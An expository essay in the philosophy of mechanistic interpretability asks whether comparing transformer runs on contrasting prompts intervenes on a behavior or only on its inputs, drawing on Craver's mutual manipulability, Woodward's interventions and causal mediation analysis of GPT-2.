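# Do prompt contrasts in transformers intervene on a behavior or only on its inputs?

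## What is a prompt contrast, and why does it matter what it manipulates?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It takes in a text, called the prompt, and computes which piece of text is likely to come next. Its behavior depends on a very large set of numerical weights that training adjusts automatically, so engineers can build a transformer without knowing how it gets from prompt to answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find this out by examining the network's internal parts. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes the field as a search for mechanisms in the philosophers' sense, meaning parts whose organized activity produces some phenomenon. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) recommends studying trained networks with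 discovery strategies from the life sciences.

In a prompt contrast, an experimenter runs a model on two or more prompts that differ in a chosen respect and compares its internal activity. One of them, the baseline prompt, is meant to lack the task or property under study. The design comes from brain imaging, where researchers subtract the activity they record during a control task from the activity they record during the task of interest. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, applied this design to language models almost unchanged. They ran the models on ten stories about a person with a false belief and ten control stories about a misleading photograph, then used the activity at the output of every layer to pick out units for reasoning about other minds. For mathematics, they compared hard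 sums with easy ones. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) applies the method to grammar by comparing grammatical sentences with their ungrammatical counterparts, and uses a t-test on the size of the activations at the last word to pick out the 1% of units that differ most.

The result is a list of parts that respond. From this list, it is easy to conclude that some part mediates the behavior. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) classes statements of that sort as claims about causal influence within the model. Whether a prompt contrast supports them depends on whether changing the prompt manipulates the behavior itself or only something that precedes and triggers it.

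### One forward pass

A forward pass is one run of the network from prompt to prediction. The network first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. Each position in the text then has one running vector, called the residual stream. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the rest of the computation as a series of additions to these vectors. Each layer of the network contains a block of attention heads followed by a block of neurons. Each block takes the running vectors as input and adds its results to them.

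Attention heads move information between positions. At position i, a head computes a weight aᵢⱼ for each position j up to and including i. The weights sum to 1. The head then adds to the running vector at i the quantity

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · xⱼ · M

where xⱼ is the running vector at position j and M is a matrix of trained weights. So M fixes what the head copies, and the aᵢⱼ fix where it copies from. The aᵢⱼ themselves depend on the text. The head multiplies xᵢ by one trained matrix to get a "query" and each xⱼ by another to get a "key", and the better a key matches the query, the larger the weight. Researchers say that a head attends to the positions with large weights, and they call the whole set of weights its attention pattern.

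Neurons, by contrast, work on one position at a time. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the running vector and applies a fixed nonlinear function to it. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation. The block then scales a fixed direction for each neuron by that neuron's activation and adds it to the running vector.

After the last layer, a final matrix converts the running vector at the last position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities. Since heads and neurons only add to the running vector, we can split the final scores into a direct contribution from each of them. A head can also affect the scores indirectly, because later heads and neurons take what it added as part of their input.

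### Two names or three

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. The model is tiny by present standards, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, but over 100,000 such sentences it scored the indirect object above the repeated name 99.3% of the time and gave it a mean probability of 49%. The measure Wang and colleagues relied on most was the logit difference, the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John", which averaged 3.56. Softmax turns a difference between scores into a ratio between probabilities, so a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John" (e^3.56 ≈ 35).

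For a baseline, Wang and colleagues kept the sentence templates but used three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Mark gave a drink to". The sentences are still grammatical, but no name occurs twice, so no single name is the right continuation. Wang and colleagues used activations from these sentences to replace those of attention heads. An original sentence and its baseline version can also be used for a plain prompt contrast, in which the experimenter runs the model on each without altering anything inside it.

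All the names are single tokens, so the two prompts line up position by position. At every position, the experimenter can record each head's attention pattern, the vector the head adds, and each neuron's activation, and then subtract one run from the other. At the second "John", a head that attends to earlier copies of the current token has a copy to attend to in the first prompt but not in the second, so its attention pattern should differ between the two runs. Wang and colleagues found such heads among the 26 to which they attribute most of the task. GPT-2 small computes scores for a next token in both runs, but the baseline removes the repeated name and, with it, the problem of choosing between two names.

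### How a worm backs up

Philosophers of science developed their account of mechanisms using biological cases. A favorite is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and crawls backward if someone strokes the front of its body with an eyebrow hair. *Mechanosensory molecules and circuits in C. elegans* (Schafer, 2014) describes how three touch neurons, the ALM pair and the single neuron AVM, trigger this reversal. They connect to another pair, AVD, which the worm needs to back away from a gentle touch. The signal then travels from AVD to the motor neurons.

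Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, use the worm to define their terms. The phenomenon, written ψ, is the behavior to be explained, which here is the worm's turning back when touched. A component is a part X of the worm whose activity φ belongs to the mechanism for ψ, for example an ALM neuron and its firing. Constitutive relevance is the relation between such parts and the behavior they help make up. Many of the worm's parts aren't relevant to the reversal, and a part that is may be irrelevant to something else the worm does. A mechanism is always for a particular behavior, such as turning or feeding, rather than for the worm as a whole. Likewise, a head in GPT-2 small may be relevant to naming the indirect object, but not to GPT-2 small in general.

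A cause of a behavior isn't always a component of its mechanism. The eyebrow hair is a cause of the worm's reversal, and mentioning it helps explain why the worm reversed just then. But the hair isn't a component of the mechanism, because it comes before the process in the worm.

### Mutual manipulability

How would an experimenter tell a component from a part that merely happens to be there? Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, proposed an answer in his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*, under the name of mutual manipulability. In the restatement by Craver and colleagues, three conditions are together enough to establish that X's φ-ing is constitutively relevant to the ψ-ing of a system S:

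1. Parthood: X is a part of S.
2. The bottom-up condition, CR1: in the circumstances that the explanation concerns, some change to X's φ-ing changes S's ψ-ing. More exactly, when an ideal intervention sets φ to a value φ₁, ψ takes on a value f(φ₁).
3. The top-down condition, CR2: in those same circumstances, some change to S's ψ-ing changes X's φ-ing. When an ideal intervention sets ψ to a value ψ₁, φ takes on a value g(ψ₁).

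The functions f and g mean only that the second variable depends on the first in some regular way. An "ideal intervention", a notion Craver took from James Woodward's theory of causation, is a manipulation of one variable that affects a second variable, if at all, only through the first. Suppose someone activates the ALM neurons with a flash of light, and the flash also startles the worm by some other route. If the worm backs up, the experiment is no evidence that ALM firing made it do so.

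Craver modeled the two conditions on experiments that neuroscientists already perform. He distinguished three common kinds, and researchers have done all three on the worm's touch neurons.

An interference experiment inhibits or removes a part and looks for a change in behavior. *Mechanisms of plasticity in a Caenorhabditis elegans mechanosensory circuit* recounts how Chalfie and colleagues killed neurons in the worm's touch circuits with a laser, then tested how the worms responded to touch. A stimulation experiment activates the part instead. *Microbial Light-Activatable Proton Pumps as Neuronal Inhibitors to Functionally Dissect Neuronal Networks* describes worms whose touch neurons carry a light-sensitive channel. Illuminating the stretch of the body that holds the AVM and ALM neurons made the worms reverse without being touched. Both kinds of experiment are bottom-up because the experimenter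 acts on a part and observes the whole.

In an activation experiment, by contrast, one gets the animal to perform the behavior, or tries to, and records from the part. For *Distinct roles for innexin gap junctions and hemichannels in mechanosensation*, the experimenters touched worms gently and recorded calcium signals, a sign of neural activity, in ALM. Activation experiments are the top-down kind, and CR2 rests on them. Craver mentions a fourth kind, in which one suppresses the behavior and records from the parts, but sets it aside as rare in neuroscience. Craver, Glennan and Povich treat it as the control condition of the activation experiment.

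Interpretability researchers have close counterparts to the bottom-up experiments. They ablate a head, replacing its activity with zero, an average or a value from another input, or they patch in activity from a different run, and observe the effect on the output. Williams and colleagues cite these techniques as the way the field already uses behavior. The obvious counterpart to the activation experiment is the prompt contrast, in which the first prompt triggers the behavior, the baseline prompt serves as the control, and the experimenter records the heads' activity.

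### When only one half succeeds

Craver gave a separate condition for irrelevance. To establish that a part is irrelevant to a behavior, it is enough to show that one can't change the behavior by intervening on the part and can't change the part by manipulating the behavior. If only one of these manipulations works, neither of his two conditions applies, and Craver and colleagues say the matter is indeterminate.

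Mixed results do occur. The worm has another touch neuron, PVM, which responds when something gently touches the rear half of the body, a touch that makes the worm speed forward. Yet Schafer reports that PVM is neither necessary nor sufficient for the escape. Recording from it gives a positive result, and killing it or driving it alone gives a negative one. It's natural to conclude that PVM has no part in the escape, but Craver's stated conditions don't license that. There is a good reason for the caution: a part that really does contribute may have a backup, so that removing it changes nothing one can measure. (People can lose a kidney and still regulate the salt balance of their blood.)

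In *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, Baumgartner and Casini (2025) doubt that Craver kept to this himself. They point to his 2007 book, which notes that blood flow in the brain increases when people perform a cognitive task. Craver rules out blood flow as a component because preventing the increase would not stop anyone from performing the task. He thus treats a mixed result as evidence of irrelevance. Baumgartner and Casini conclude that the book needs a test that is necessary as well as sufficient, while Craver, Glennan and Povich maintain that it offered only a sufficient one. The book's explicit wording favors this weaker reading, although its use of examples favors the stronger one. The weaker reading is safer to work with, and on that reading a mixed result doesn't establish whether something is a component.

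In a transformer, neither half of mutual manipulability can substitute for the other. Suppose ablating some head in GPT-2 small lowers the score of "Mary". CR1 then appears satisfied, and the head is certainly part of the network, but mutual manipulability also requires the top-down result before the head counts as constitutively relevant. If instead the head responds to the repeated name but ablating it has no effect, the head is like PVM.

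### The behavior, or what sets it off

Much therefore depends on whether a prompt contrast is a top-down experiment in the sense that CR2 requires. Craver's 2007 book gives some reason to think it is. He writes that one intervenes on a system's behavior by providing the conditions under which the system regularly performs it. Touching the worm's head does this for the reversal, and giving GPT-2 small a sentence with a repeated name seems to do it for naming the indirect object. Craver was writing about neuroscience, so applying his account to prompts is an extrapolation, but it seems a small one.

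But the touch was also the standard example of a cause outside the mechanism. Baumgartner and Casini say that tapping the worm changes the input to the phenomenon, and that changing the phenomenon itself would require something like rewiring the worm's brain. Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, had already argued that Craver's test does not fit the theory of intervention he built it on. Their objection was mainly to the top-down half of the test. The same doubt applies to a prompt. When the experimenter replaces the second "John" with "Mark", she directly changes a token at the input, and any differences in the heads and the final scores come afterwards.

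If changing the prompt manipulates the behavior, then recording the heads can supply the top-down half of mutual manipulability, and a matching ablation can complete the test. If it only changes an upstream cause of both the heads' activity and the answer, the recording still shows that the words of the prompt affect what the heads do. But the eyebrow hair affects ALM in the same way, so counting the recording as evidence that a head helps make up the behavior would require some justification other than CR2.

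## Can anyone intervene on a behavior with respect to its own parts?

The top-down half of Craver's test, CR2, requires an ideal intervention on a behavior with respect to one of its parts. The experimenter has to change what the whole system does, and the part may change only as a result. Harinen (2014), in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness*, explains that this is awkward because ideal interventions belong to causal models, but a model of a mechanism also contains non-causal relations, such as the one between a whole and its parts.

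### Four conditions on an intervention

Woodward published the conditions in 2003. Baumgartner and Gebharter go back to the exact wording because they suspect that many philosophers have relied on a merely intuitive idea of an intervention. Suppose someone uses a manipulation I to find out whether X affects Y. In plain words, I is an ideal intervention on X with respect to Y if:

1. I changes X.
2. I overrides X's other causes, so that X depends on I alone.
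3. I can affect Y only by way of X.
4. I isn't correlated with any other cause of Y that works by a route around X.

Ablating a head in GPT-2 small can meet all four conditions. Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether a head in the ninth layer affects the score of "Mary", so she replaces the vector that the head adds with a fixed one. This changes the head's output and stops the prompt from determining it. Since she alters nothing else, the replacement can affect the score only through that head's output. Condition 4 would fail if she ablated the head only on unusually hard sentences, because their difficulty might lower the score anyway. She can avoid this by ablating it on every sentence.

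Woodward also defines causation in terms of these interventions. Roughly, X causes Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y while everything that isn't on a route between them is held fixed. So on this theory, anyone who changes Y by an ideal intervention on X has shown that X causes Y. That's the result one wants for a head and a later score, but it's a problem for a behavior and its own part, because Craver and most others in the debate hold that constitutive relevance isn't a kind of causation.

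### Three routes to the part

Now let X be a whole behavior, ψ, and let Y be φ, the activity of one of its parts. Baumgartner and Gebharter argue that nobody can then meet condition 3. They start from the principle, generally accepted by philosophers of mechanism, that a behavior supervenes on the activities of its components, which means it can't change unless at least one of those activities changes too. The activities can change without changing the behavior, though, just as the terms of a sum can change from 3 and 4 to 2 and 5 and leave the total at 7.

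Suppose the experimenter has a manipulation I that changes ψ. By supervenience, some component changes whenever ψ does, so on Woodward's definition I causes a change in that component as well as in the behavior. There are three ways this could happen:

- **I → ψ → φ.** The manipulation changes the behavior, which then changes the part. This is what CR2 seems to describe, and it would satisfy condition 3. But it makes the behavior a cause of its own component, and so it turns constitutive relevance into causation.
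- **I → φ → ψ.** The manipulation changes the part, which then changes the behavior. Here the component is a cause of the whole to which it belongs, which is no better. It's also the wrong experiment, because someone who does this has intervened on the part, and at most she has evidence for CR1.
- **φ ← I → ψ.** The manipulation changes both, by separate routes. Whole and part don't cause each other, so this is the only option left. But now I affects φ by a route that doesn't pass through ψ, which violates condition 3.

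Baumgartner and Gebharter illustrate this with the Mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. Certain cells release potassium ions and lose internal pressure, their tissue collapses, and the leaves fold. Baumgartner and Gebharter classify the touch as a common cause of the folding and the potassium release, although it looks like a textbook example of a top-down intervention. They argue that the same holds for any other way of making the leaves fold.

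Nothing can pass Craver's test. If passing is necessary as well as sufficient for being a constituent, as Baumgartner and Gebharter read the test, then no behavior has any constituents. If passing is only sufficient, this doesn't follow, but the test still can't establish that a head is a component.

The premise of supervenience holds for transformers. Given the weights, a forward pass is a series of vectors and operations on them, so two runs can't differ as wholes if they agree at every step.

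### Why wholes don't cause their parts

The objection can be made without supervenience, using only the relation of part to whole. Craver and colleagues restate it this way, although it counts against their own view. They follow the philosopher David Lewis, who held that a cause and its effect must be distinct events, meaning that they don't overlap and that neither implies the other. In Lewis's example, my speaking a whole sentence doesn't cause my speaking the first half of it. Craver and colleagues apply this to a touch neuron in the worm. When the neuron fires, its voltage rises to a peak and then falls. The whole spike can't cause its own rising phase, because that phase is part of it. The rising phase can't cause the whole spike either, because it would then have to cause itself.

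This makes CR2 inconsistent with two claims taken together: that wholes don't cause their parts, and that whatever changes under an ideal intervention on X is an effect of X. Woodward's theory implies the second claim. Romero (2015), in *Why There Isn't Inter-Level Causation in Mechanisms*, describes the conflict as an inconsistent triad of Woodward's theory, Craver's test and the arguments against causation between levels. Romero thinks a suitable interpretation removes the inconsistency, and proposes to explain how levels are related without causation between them.

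According to Baumgartner and Gebharter, Bert Leuridan had already argued in 2012 that constitutive relevance is a special, two-way form of causation, because Woodward's theory makes a whole and its part causes of each other if one can manipulate each through the other. Baumgartner and Gebharter grant that this blocks their argument. If a behavior can cause changes in its parts, an intervention can affect φ by way of ψ, as condition 3 requires.

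Treating the relation between a behavior and its parts as causal creates a loop in which the whole and each component instantly affect each other. Craver and Bechtel (2007), in *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, use an argument from Jaegwon Kim to explain the problem with such loops. Suppose a component acquires some property and thereby causes the whole to behave in a certain way at the same moment. Suppose also that this behavior causes the component to acquire the property. Then neither can happen until the other has. Transformers add a further problem, because within a forward pass later layers take in what earlier layers have added, never the reverse. If the naming of "Mary" as a whole caused the activity of a head in GPT-2 small's ninth layer, part of the cause would be the activity of three layers that hadn't run yet.

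### Clumsiness and overlap

Philosophers call an intervention fat-handed if it affects the outcome by more than one route, like a hand that reaches for one switch and presses two. One example is the flash of light that both activates the worm's ALM neurons and startles the worm. Baumgartner and Gebharter argue that every top-down intervention is fat-handed, because it acts on the behavior and on a part of it at once.

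Craver and colleagues think the term "fat-handed" confuses the issue. A fat-handed intervention is ordinarily a problem because it changes two independent things, either of which might have produced the effect. The worm might have backed up because ALM fired or because the light startled it, and an experimenter with a better light could find out which. A behavior and its component aren't independent in this way. Changing the behavior necessarily changes some of what it consists of, so even a more precise instrument couldn't change the behavior alone.

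They're right about the difference, but it doesn't solve the problem for CR2 as Craver wrote it in 2007. If the overlap is unavoidable, so is the violation of condition 3. Craver and colleagues in effect concede this when they reject the idea that interlevel experiments involve intervening on a whole with respect to its parts.

A change of prompt can also be fat-handed in the ordinary sense. Replacing the second "John" with "Mark" removes the repetition but also introduces a different name, so a head whose activity changes might be responding to either. This overlap is accidental, and an experimenter can reduce it by averaging over many names. But no choice of names would let her change how the model completes the sentence without changing any vector inside it.

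### Woodward's exemption

Woodward recognized that the original conditions go wrong for variables that depend on each other non-causally. An experimenter can't change a behavior while holding fixed everything it supervenes on, so it makes little sense to require this. (Craver and colleagues agree, but think the deeper reason is that one variable describes a part of what the other describes.) In 2011 Woodward therefore proposed an exemption, which Baumgartner and Gebharter reconstruct as follows. An intervention on X may affect Y by a route that bypasses X, as long as that route passes through something X supervenes on. And to show that X causes Y, one needn't hold fixed the things X or Y supervenes on.

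Under the relaxed conditions, touching the Mimosa counts as an intervention on the folding of its leaves. The touch affects the potassium ions by a route that doesn't go through the folding, but the exemption allows this because the folding supervenes on what the ions do. However, the relaxed definition of causation then makes the folding and the release of potassium causes of each other. Baumgartner and Gebharter fix this by adding the condition that X causes Y only if some intervention could change X strictly before Y changes. A behavior and its parts change over the same period, so neither counts as a cause of the other. This makes mutual manipulability consistent with the view that constitution isn't causation.

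But consistency with constitution isn't evidence for it. Suppose a head is active when GPT-2 small favors "Mary" and inactive on the three-name baseline, where the model favors no name in particular. We'd expect this if the head's activity helps make up the naming, but also if the prompt affects the head and the naming separately and the head contributes nothing. Baumgartner and Gebharter conclude that correlations under common causes can't distinguish a model with constitution from one without it.

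They apply this conclusion to both halves of the test, because on their account a bottom-up intervention that satisfies the test also changes part and whole together. That seems too pessimistic for an ablation in a transformer. The score of "Mary" is computed after the head and doesn't contain it, so the original four conditions apply without any exemption. If ablating the head lowers the score, the experimenter has ordinary evidence that the head affects it. The worry about evidence is much harder to answer for the top-down half, where she has only a prompt that changes everything downstream of it.

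### Looking for a surgical cause

To restore the link with evidence, Baumgartner and Gebharter propose trying many more manipulations. If the behavior and its supposed parts merely shared some causes, someone should eventually find a cause that changes the behavior but none of the parts. If every cause found also changes at least one part, constitution would explain why, while a few shared causes would not. So they add a second requirement to mutual manipulability, the fat-handedness criterion. Under this criterion, every intervention on the behavior must be a common cause of the behavior and at least one of the proposed parts. They admit that evidence can support such a claim only inductively, since the next experiment might turn up an exception.

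Krickel, in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, finds this unsatisfactory, partly because the criterion applies to a set of parts and doesn't pick out the individual members that matter. Hitting a moving car with a big enough hammer both stops it and breaks its windshield. The windshield isn't a component of the mechanism by which the car drives, but Krickel sees nothing in the criterion that excludes it. The same problem arises for transformers. Every intervention on GPT-2 small's naming of "Mary" changes something the model computes between prompt and scores. The set of everything it computes there therefore meets the criterion trivially, and we learn nothing about any particular head.

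Romero ties the criterion to individual parts. As Krickel reconstructs it, Romero's version also requires every intervention on a component to be an intervention on the behavior. Krickel argues that this is too strict because some changes to a genuine component don't affect the behavior. For example, GPT-2 small will still favor "Mary" after a slight change to an attention head's output.

Craver wanted top-down experiments to separate components from background conditions. People can't complete the stem of a word unless their heart is beating, so stopping the heart stops the behavior. But giving them a word stem to complete doesn't change the heartbeat, so Craver denied that the heart is a component. If every intervention on part or whole is an intervention on both, bottom-up and top-down experiments are no longer distinct, and Krickel also objects that this removes the means of excluding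 the heart. A prompt contrast serves the same purpose as Craver's top-down experiments. GPT-2 small may contain neurons that respond identically to every sentence and without which it would produce nonsense. Ablating them would lower the score of "Mary", and only a comparison between prompts would show that they have nothing specifically to do with repeated names.

### Early and late stages of a behavior

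Krickel's own solution is to stop treating the behavior as a single variable. A behavior takes time, so it has earlier and later stages, and a component's activity at one moment can be wholly distinct from what the system does as a whole at another. Lewis's ban then doesn't apply, and a stage of the behavior can cause a component's activity or be an effect of it. On Krickel's definition, a part's activity is constitutively relevant to a behavior if and only if:

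1. the activity takes place within the system, during the behavior;
2. some stage of the behavior is a cause of the activity; and
3. some stage of the behavior is an effect of the activity.

So manipulability is causal on this account, but constitutive relevance, which relates the component to the behavior as a whole, still isn't.

Krickel's example is a mouse in a Morris water maze, a pool of cloudy liquid with a platform hidden below the surface. If the mouse starts from a different spot, activity should later differ in its hippocampus, a brain region that helps it track its location. Interfering with the hippocampus should make the mouse take longer to find the platform. The hippocampus therefore counts as a component. The mouse's stomach doesn't, because its activity neither depends on earlier stages of the swim nor affects later ones.

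A forward pass also has stages, since we can treat the states of the running vectors after each layer as stages in GPT-2 small's completing the sentence. The states before the ninth layer affect what a head in that layer adds, and what it adds affects the states after it. If we count the conversion of tokens into vectors as the first stage of the behavior, changing the prompt even meets Woodward's original conditions for an intervention on that stage with respect to the head, because the prompt completely determines those first vectors and affects the head only through them. So on Krickel's account, a prompt contrast can be a top-down experiment.

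Whether changing the prompt intervenes on the behavior depends on where the behavior starts, though. Krickel treats putting the mouse into the pool as the first stage of its navigating. Someone else might say that the mouse starts to navigate only once it's in the water, and that putting it there causes the navigating but isn't part of it. The same person would say that GPT-2 small starts to name the indirect object only after it has received the prompt. Researchers could still intervene on later stages of the behavior by altering the running vectors directly, but that is a different experiment from changing the prompt.

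Another problem Krickel discusses is that the account's conditions concern causation between particular events. They therefore apply only to one swim by one mouse, and nobody can intervene on a swim that has already happened. Krickel suggests comparing very similar swims by different mice and generalizing from those. Several mice are needed because any one may be unusual. If a mouse's stomach growled whenever it moved fast, and the growling affected how it moved, the growling would be constitutively relevant to that mouse's movements. Such comparisons are easy in a transformer, because an experimenter can run the same weights on the same prompt twice and change a single activation the second time.

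The components active at the beginning and end of a behavior present another difficulty, because nothing in the behavior comes before the first or after the last. Krickel replies that one can divide the first and last stages further. In a transformer, this works for the heads in the first layer, since the network has already converted the tokens into vectors. It doesn't work for the conversion itself, because only the prompt comes before it, so the answer there depends on whether the prompt belongs to the behavior.

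Krickel also acknowledges an objection that needs an answer but doesn't attempt one. If stages of the whole cause changes in its components, causation runs from a higher level to a lower one, and critics of downward causation argue that lower-level causes already suffice for every such change.

The account also creates a more practical problem for interpretability. Because all the heads in a transformer share the same running vectors, almost any change to an early head will slightly alter almost every later head, and almost every head will have some small effect on the scores. No head in GPT-2 small is as isolated from anything the model does as a mouse's stomach is from its navigation. Taken literally, Krickel's conditions would make nearly the whole network constitutively relevant to naming the indirect object, whereas Wang and colleagues attributed most of the task to 26 of the 144 heads.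 Anyone applying the account to transformers would have to say how large an effect must be to count.

### Top-down talk without top-down causes

Craver and Bechtel argue that we can make sense of what scientists say without positing causation between levels. In one of their examples, Hal starts a game of tennis and his muscle cells begin to use more glucose. Craver and Bechtel explain this change without treating the game as its cause. Hal's playing consists partly of signals from his nerves to his muscles. Those signals make the muscle cells contract, which turns ATP, the molecule that supplies the energy, into ADP. The extra ADP allows the cells to break down more glucose. Every causal step links one component to another, and the only relation between levels is that these components' activities help make up the playing. Craver and Bechtel call this combination of causation within a level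 and constitution between levels a mechanistically mediated effect.

The same translation works for a prompt contrast. "The head became active because the model was naming the indirect object" describes a series of changes inside the model, although it sounds like causation from the whole to the part. The repeated name changed the first vectors, these changed what earlier heads and neurons added, and that changed the activity of the head, which may itself be part of the naming.

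This translation explains the top-down language but doesn't satisfy CR2, because it includes no ideal intervention on the naming with respect to the head. Craver and colleagues later revised CR2 similarly, so that the experimenter only sets up the conditions that start the behavior.

The translation also allows for parts that change with the whole but contribute nothing to what it does. In Craver and Bechtel's example, Ignatius pushes a cart full of hotdogs to a street corner. The hotdogs are part of the loaded cart and get there because it does, but they don't help move it. Hal's muscle cells, on the other hand, supply the energy for his game. Someone who recorded only whether the parts changed when the whole did would get the same positive result for the hotdogs and the muscle cells. An attention head that responds to a repeated name could contribute to the behavior, as the muscle cells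 do, or only change along with it, as the hotdogs do.

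## What does changing the prompt alter inside a transformer?

Engineers fix the order of a transformer's operations before training, whereas researchers have to discover which parts of a worm affect which others. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) treats the network as a directed acyclic graph, which is a set of points joined by arrows from causes to effects, with no loops. Every point lies on a path from the input to the output. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) likewise treats everything a network computes between input and output as its full causal graph.

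### The arrows of a forward pass

In GPT-2 small's causal graph, arrows run from the tokens through twelve layers to the scores, and none leads back to an earlier layer or position. Choosing a prompt is an ideal intervention on the tokens because the experimenter's choice alone determines them and can affect attention heads and scores only through them. The experimenter can run any prompt, so the choice needn't be correlated with anything else that affects the result.

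Changing the prompt alters a transformer's activations but not its trained weights. Holtzman and Tan (2025) write in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* that prompting doesn't alter a model's internals, but this is true only of the weights.

Another advantage over experiments on people, which Vig and colleagues mention, is that a network can process the same sentence with and without an alteration. A medical trial has to compare different patients, because a patient can't both take a drug and not take it.

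The scores are at the end of the graph, and no head takes them as input. In the theory of causation that Millière and Buckner (2024) apply to language models in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, intervening on an effect doesn't change its cause. If someone overwrote the score of "Mary" at the end of a pass, no head would change. So if "the behavior" means the finished output, a prompt changes a head before it changes the behavior, and can't change the head by way of the behavior. If "the behavior" means the whole process from tokens to scores, a new prompt does change it, but only stage by stage.

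This applies to a single forward pass. When a model writes a longer text, it adds each new token to the input of the next pass, so the output of one pass can affect the heads in the next. This can greatly change an experiment's results. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) reports that zeroing three attention heads in Gemma-4-26B, a model that handles images and text, reduced its accuracy on a matching task to chance when it answered directly. When the damaged model wrote out its reasoning first, it got every answer right. Even then, the heads that produce the final answer are affected by the text written before it, not by the answer itself.

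### A model with three parts

A toy model shows what a recording can and can't detect. Let P be 1 for a prompt with a repeated name and 0 for a baseline without one. The model has three components, A, B and C, and an output Y, which we can think of as the score difference between two names:

A = P
B = P
C = 1
Y = 2AC + P

On the baseline, A and B are 0, C is 1 and Y is 0. On the prompt with the repeated name, all three components are 1 and Y is 3. An experimenter can record the components on both prompts, or run the model at P = 1 and set one component to zero:

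| Component | Value at P = 0 | Value at P = 1 | Y at P = 1 with the component set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Changing the prompt affects A and B identically. Setting either A or C to zero has an effect because it makes the product 2AC zero. A is the only component that has an effect in both experiments.

B changes whenever the output does, but nothing depends on it. The output needs C, but the choice of prompt doesn't affect C. Recording more prompts wouldn't reveal that A contributes to the output and B doesn't, because A and B always have the same value as each other.

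### Total, direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable, called a mediator. In an example that Vig and colleagues take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a drug gives some patients a headache, so they take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The drug is the treatment and the aspirin is the mediator. When researchers apply this method to a transformer, the prompt is the treatment and a component of the model is the mediator.

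Write Y(p, a) for the output when the prompt is p and component A has the value a, and A(p) for the value A naturally takes on prompt p. Then there are three effects to calculate:

- The **total effect** is the change in the output when the prompt changes and A responds as usual: Y(1, A(1)) − Y(0, A(0)) = 3 − 0 = 3.
- The **direct effect** is the change in the output when the prompt changes but A keeps its baseline value: Y(1, A(0)) − Y(0, A(0)) = 1 − 0 = 1.
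- The **indirect effect** is the change in the output when the prompt stays at baseline but A takes the value it would have on the other prompt: Y(0, A(1)) − Y(0, A(0)) = 2 − 0 = 2.

"Direct" means only that the effect bypasses A. In a transformer it may still pass through hundreds of other components.

For both B and C, the direct effect is 3 and the indirect effect is 0, even though setting C to zero lowers the output by 2. C has the same value on both prompts, so copying it from one run into the other changes nothing. It helps produce the output but doesn't transmit the difference between the prompts. Whether an experimenter counts C as important therefore depends on what she replaces it with.

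By itself, a prompt contrast measures only A(1) − A(0), the effect of the treatment on the mediator, which is none of these three effects for a component. Comparing the outputs also gives the total effect, but as Mueller and colleagues note, that depends only on the input and doesn't implicate any particular component. Finding the indirect effect requires a state with P at 0 and A at 1, which no prompt in the toy model produces. The experimenter can create it by activation patching, which means copying A's value from one run into the other.

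In the toy model the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, but they don't always. Suppose the last rule were Y = 2AC + AP. The total effect would still be 3, but the direct effect would be 0 and the indirect effect 2. The missing 1 appears only when A and P are both 1, so changing just one of them doesn't produce it. The direction of patching would matter too. Copying A's active value into the baseline run would raise the output by 2, while copying its baseline value into the other run would lower it by 3. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, offers both directions because the first tests whether a component can produce the effect alone and the second tests whether the effect needs that component.

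The total effect is harder to break down when there are many mediators. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) uses a version of the analysis that gives each mediator its own indirect effect and adds one more term. The effects then sum to the total without any assumption about the order in which the mediators affect one another.

### From nurse to man

Vig and colleagues brought this method to language models in a study of gender bias. They gave prompts such as "The nurse said that" to versions of GPT-2 and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. In their worked example, "he" had a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to about 13.1 (31.5% to 2.4%). They defined the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, here 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

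Combining 17 sentence templates with 169 professions produced 2,873 prompts. The average total effect was about 112 in GPT-2 small and 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the effect came from training.

They then looked for the components that transmit it. They use "neuron" to mean a single number in a word's vector after some layer, rather than a unit in a block of neurons. They ran the model on the original sentence but set selected neurons at the profession word to the values they would have if that word were "man" or "woman". Changing about 4% of the neurons was enough to match the effect of changing them all. But 57% of those neurons were in the word vectors and the first layer after them. Copying their values comes close to replacing the word itself, so we learn less about the model's later processing than we might expect from the small percentage.

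The separate effects of these neurons also added up to far less than their combined effect. In GPT-2 small, they summed to 4.0, whereas changing all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. Testing neurons only one at a time would therefore have missed nearly all of the effect.

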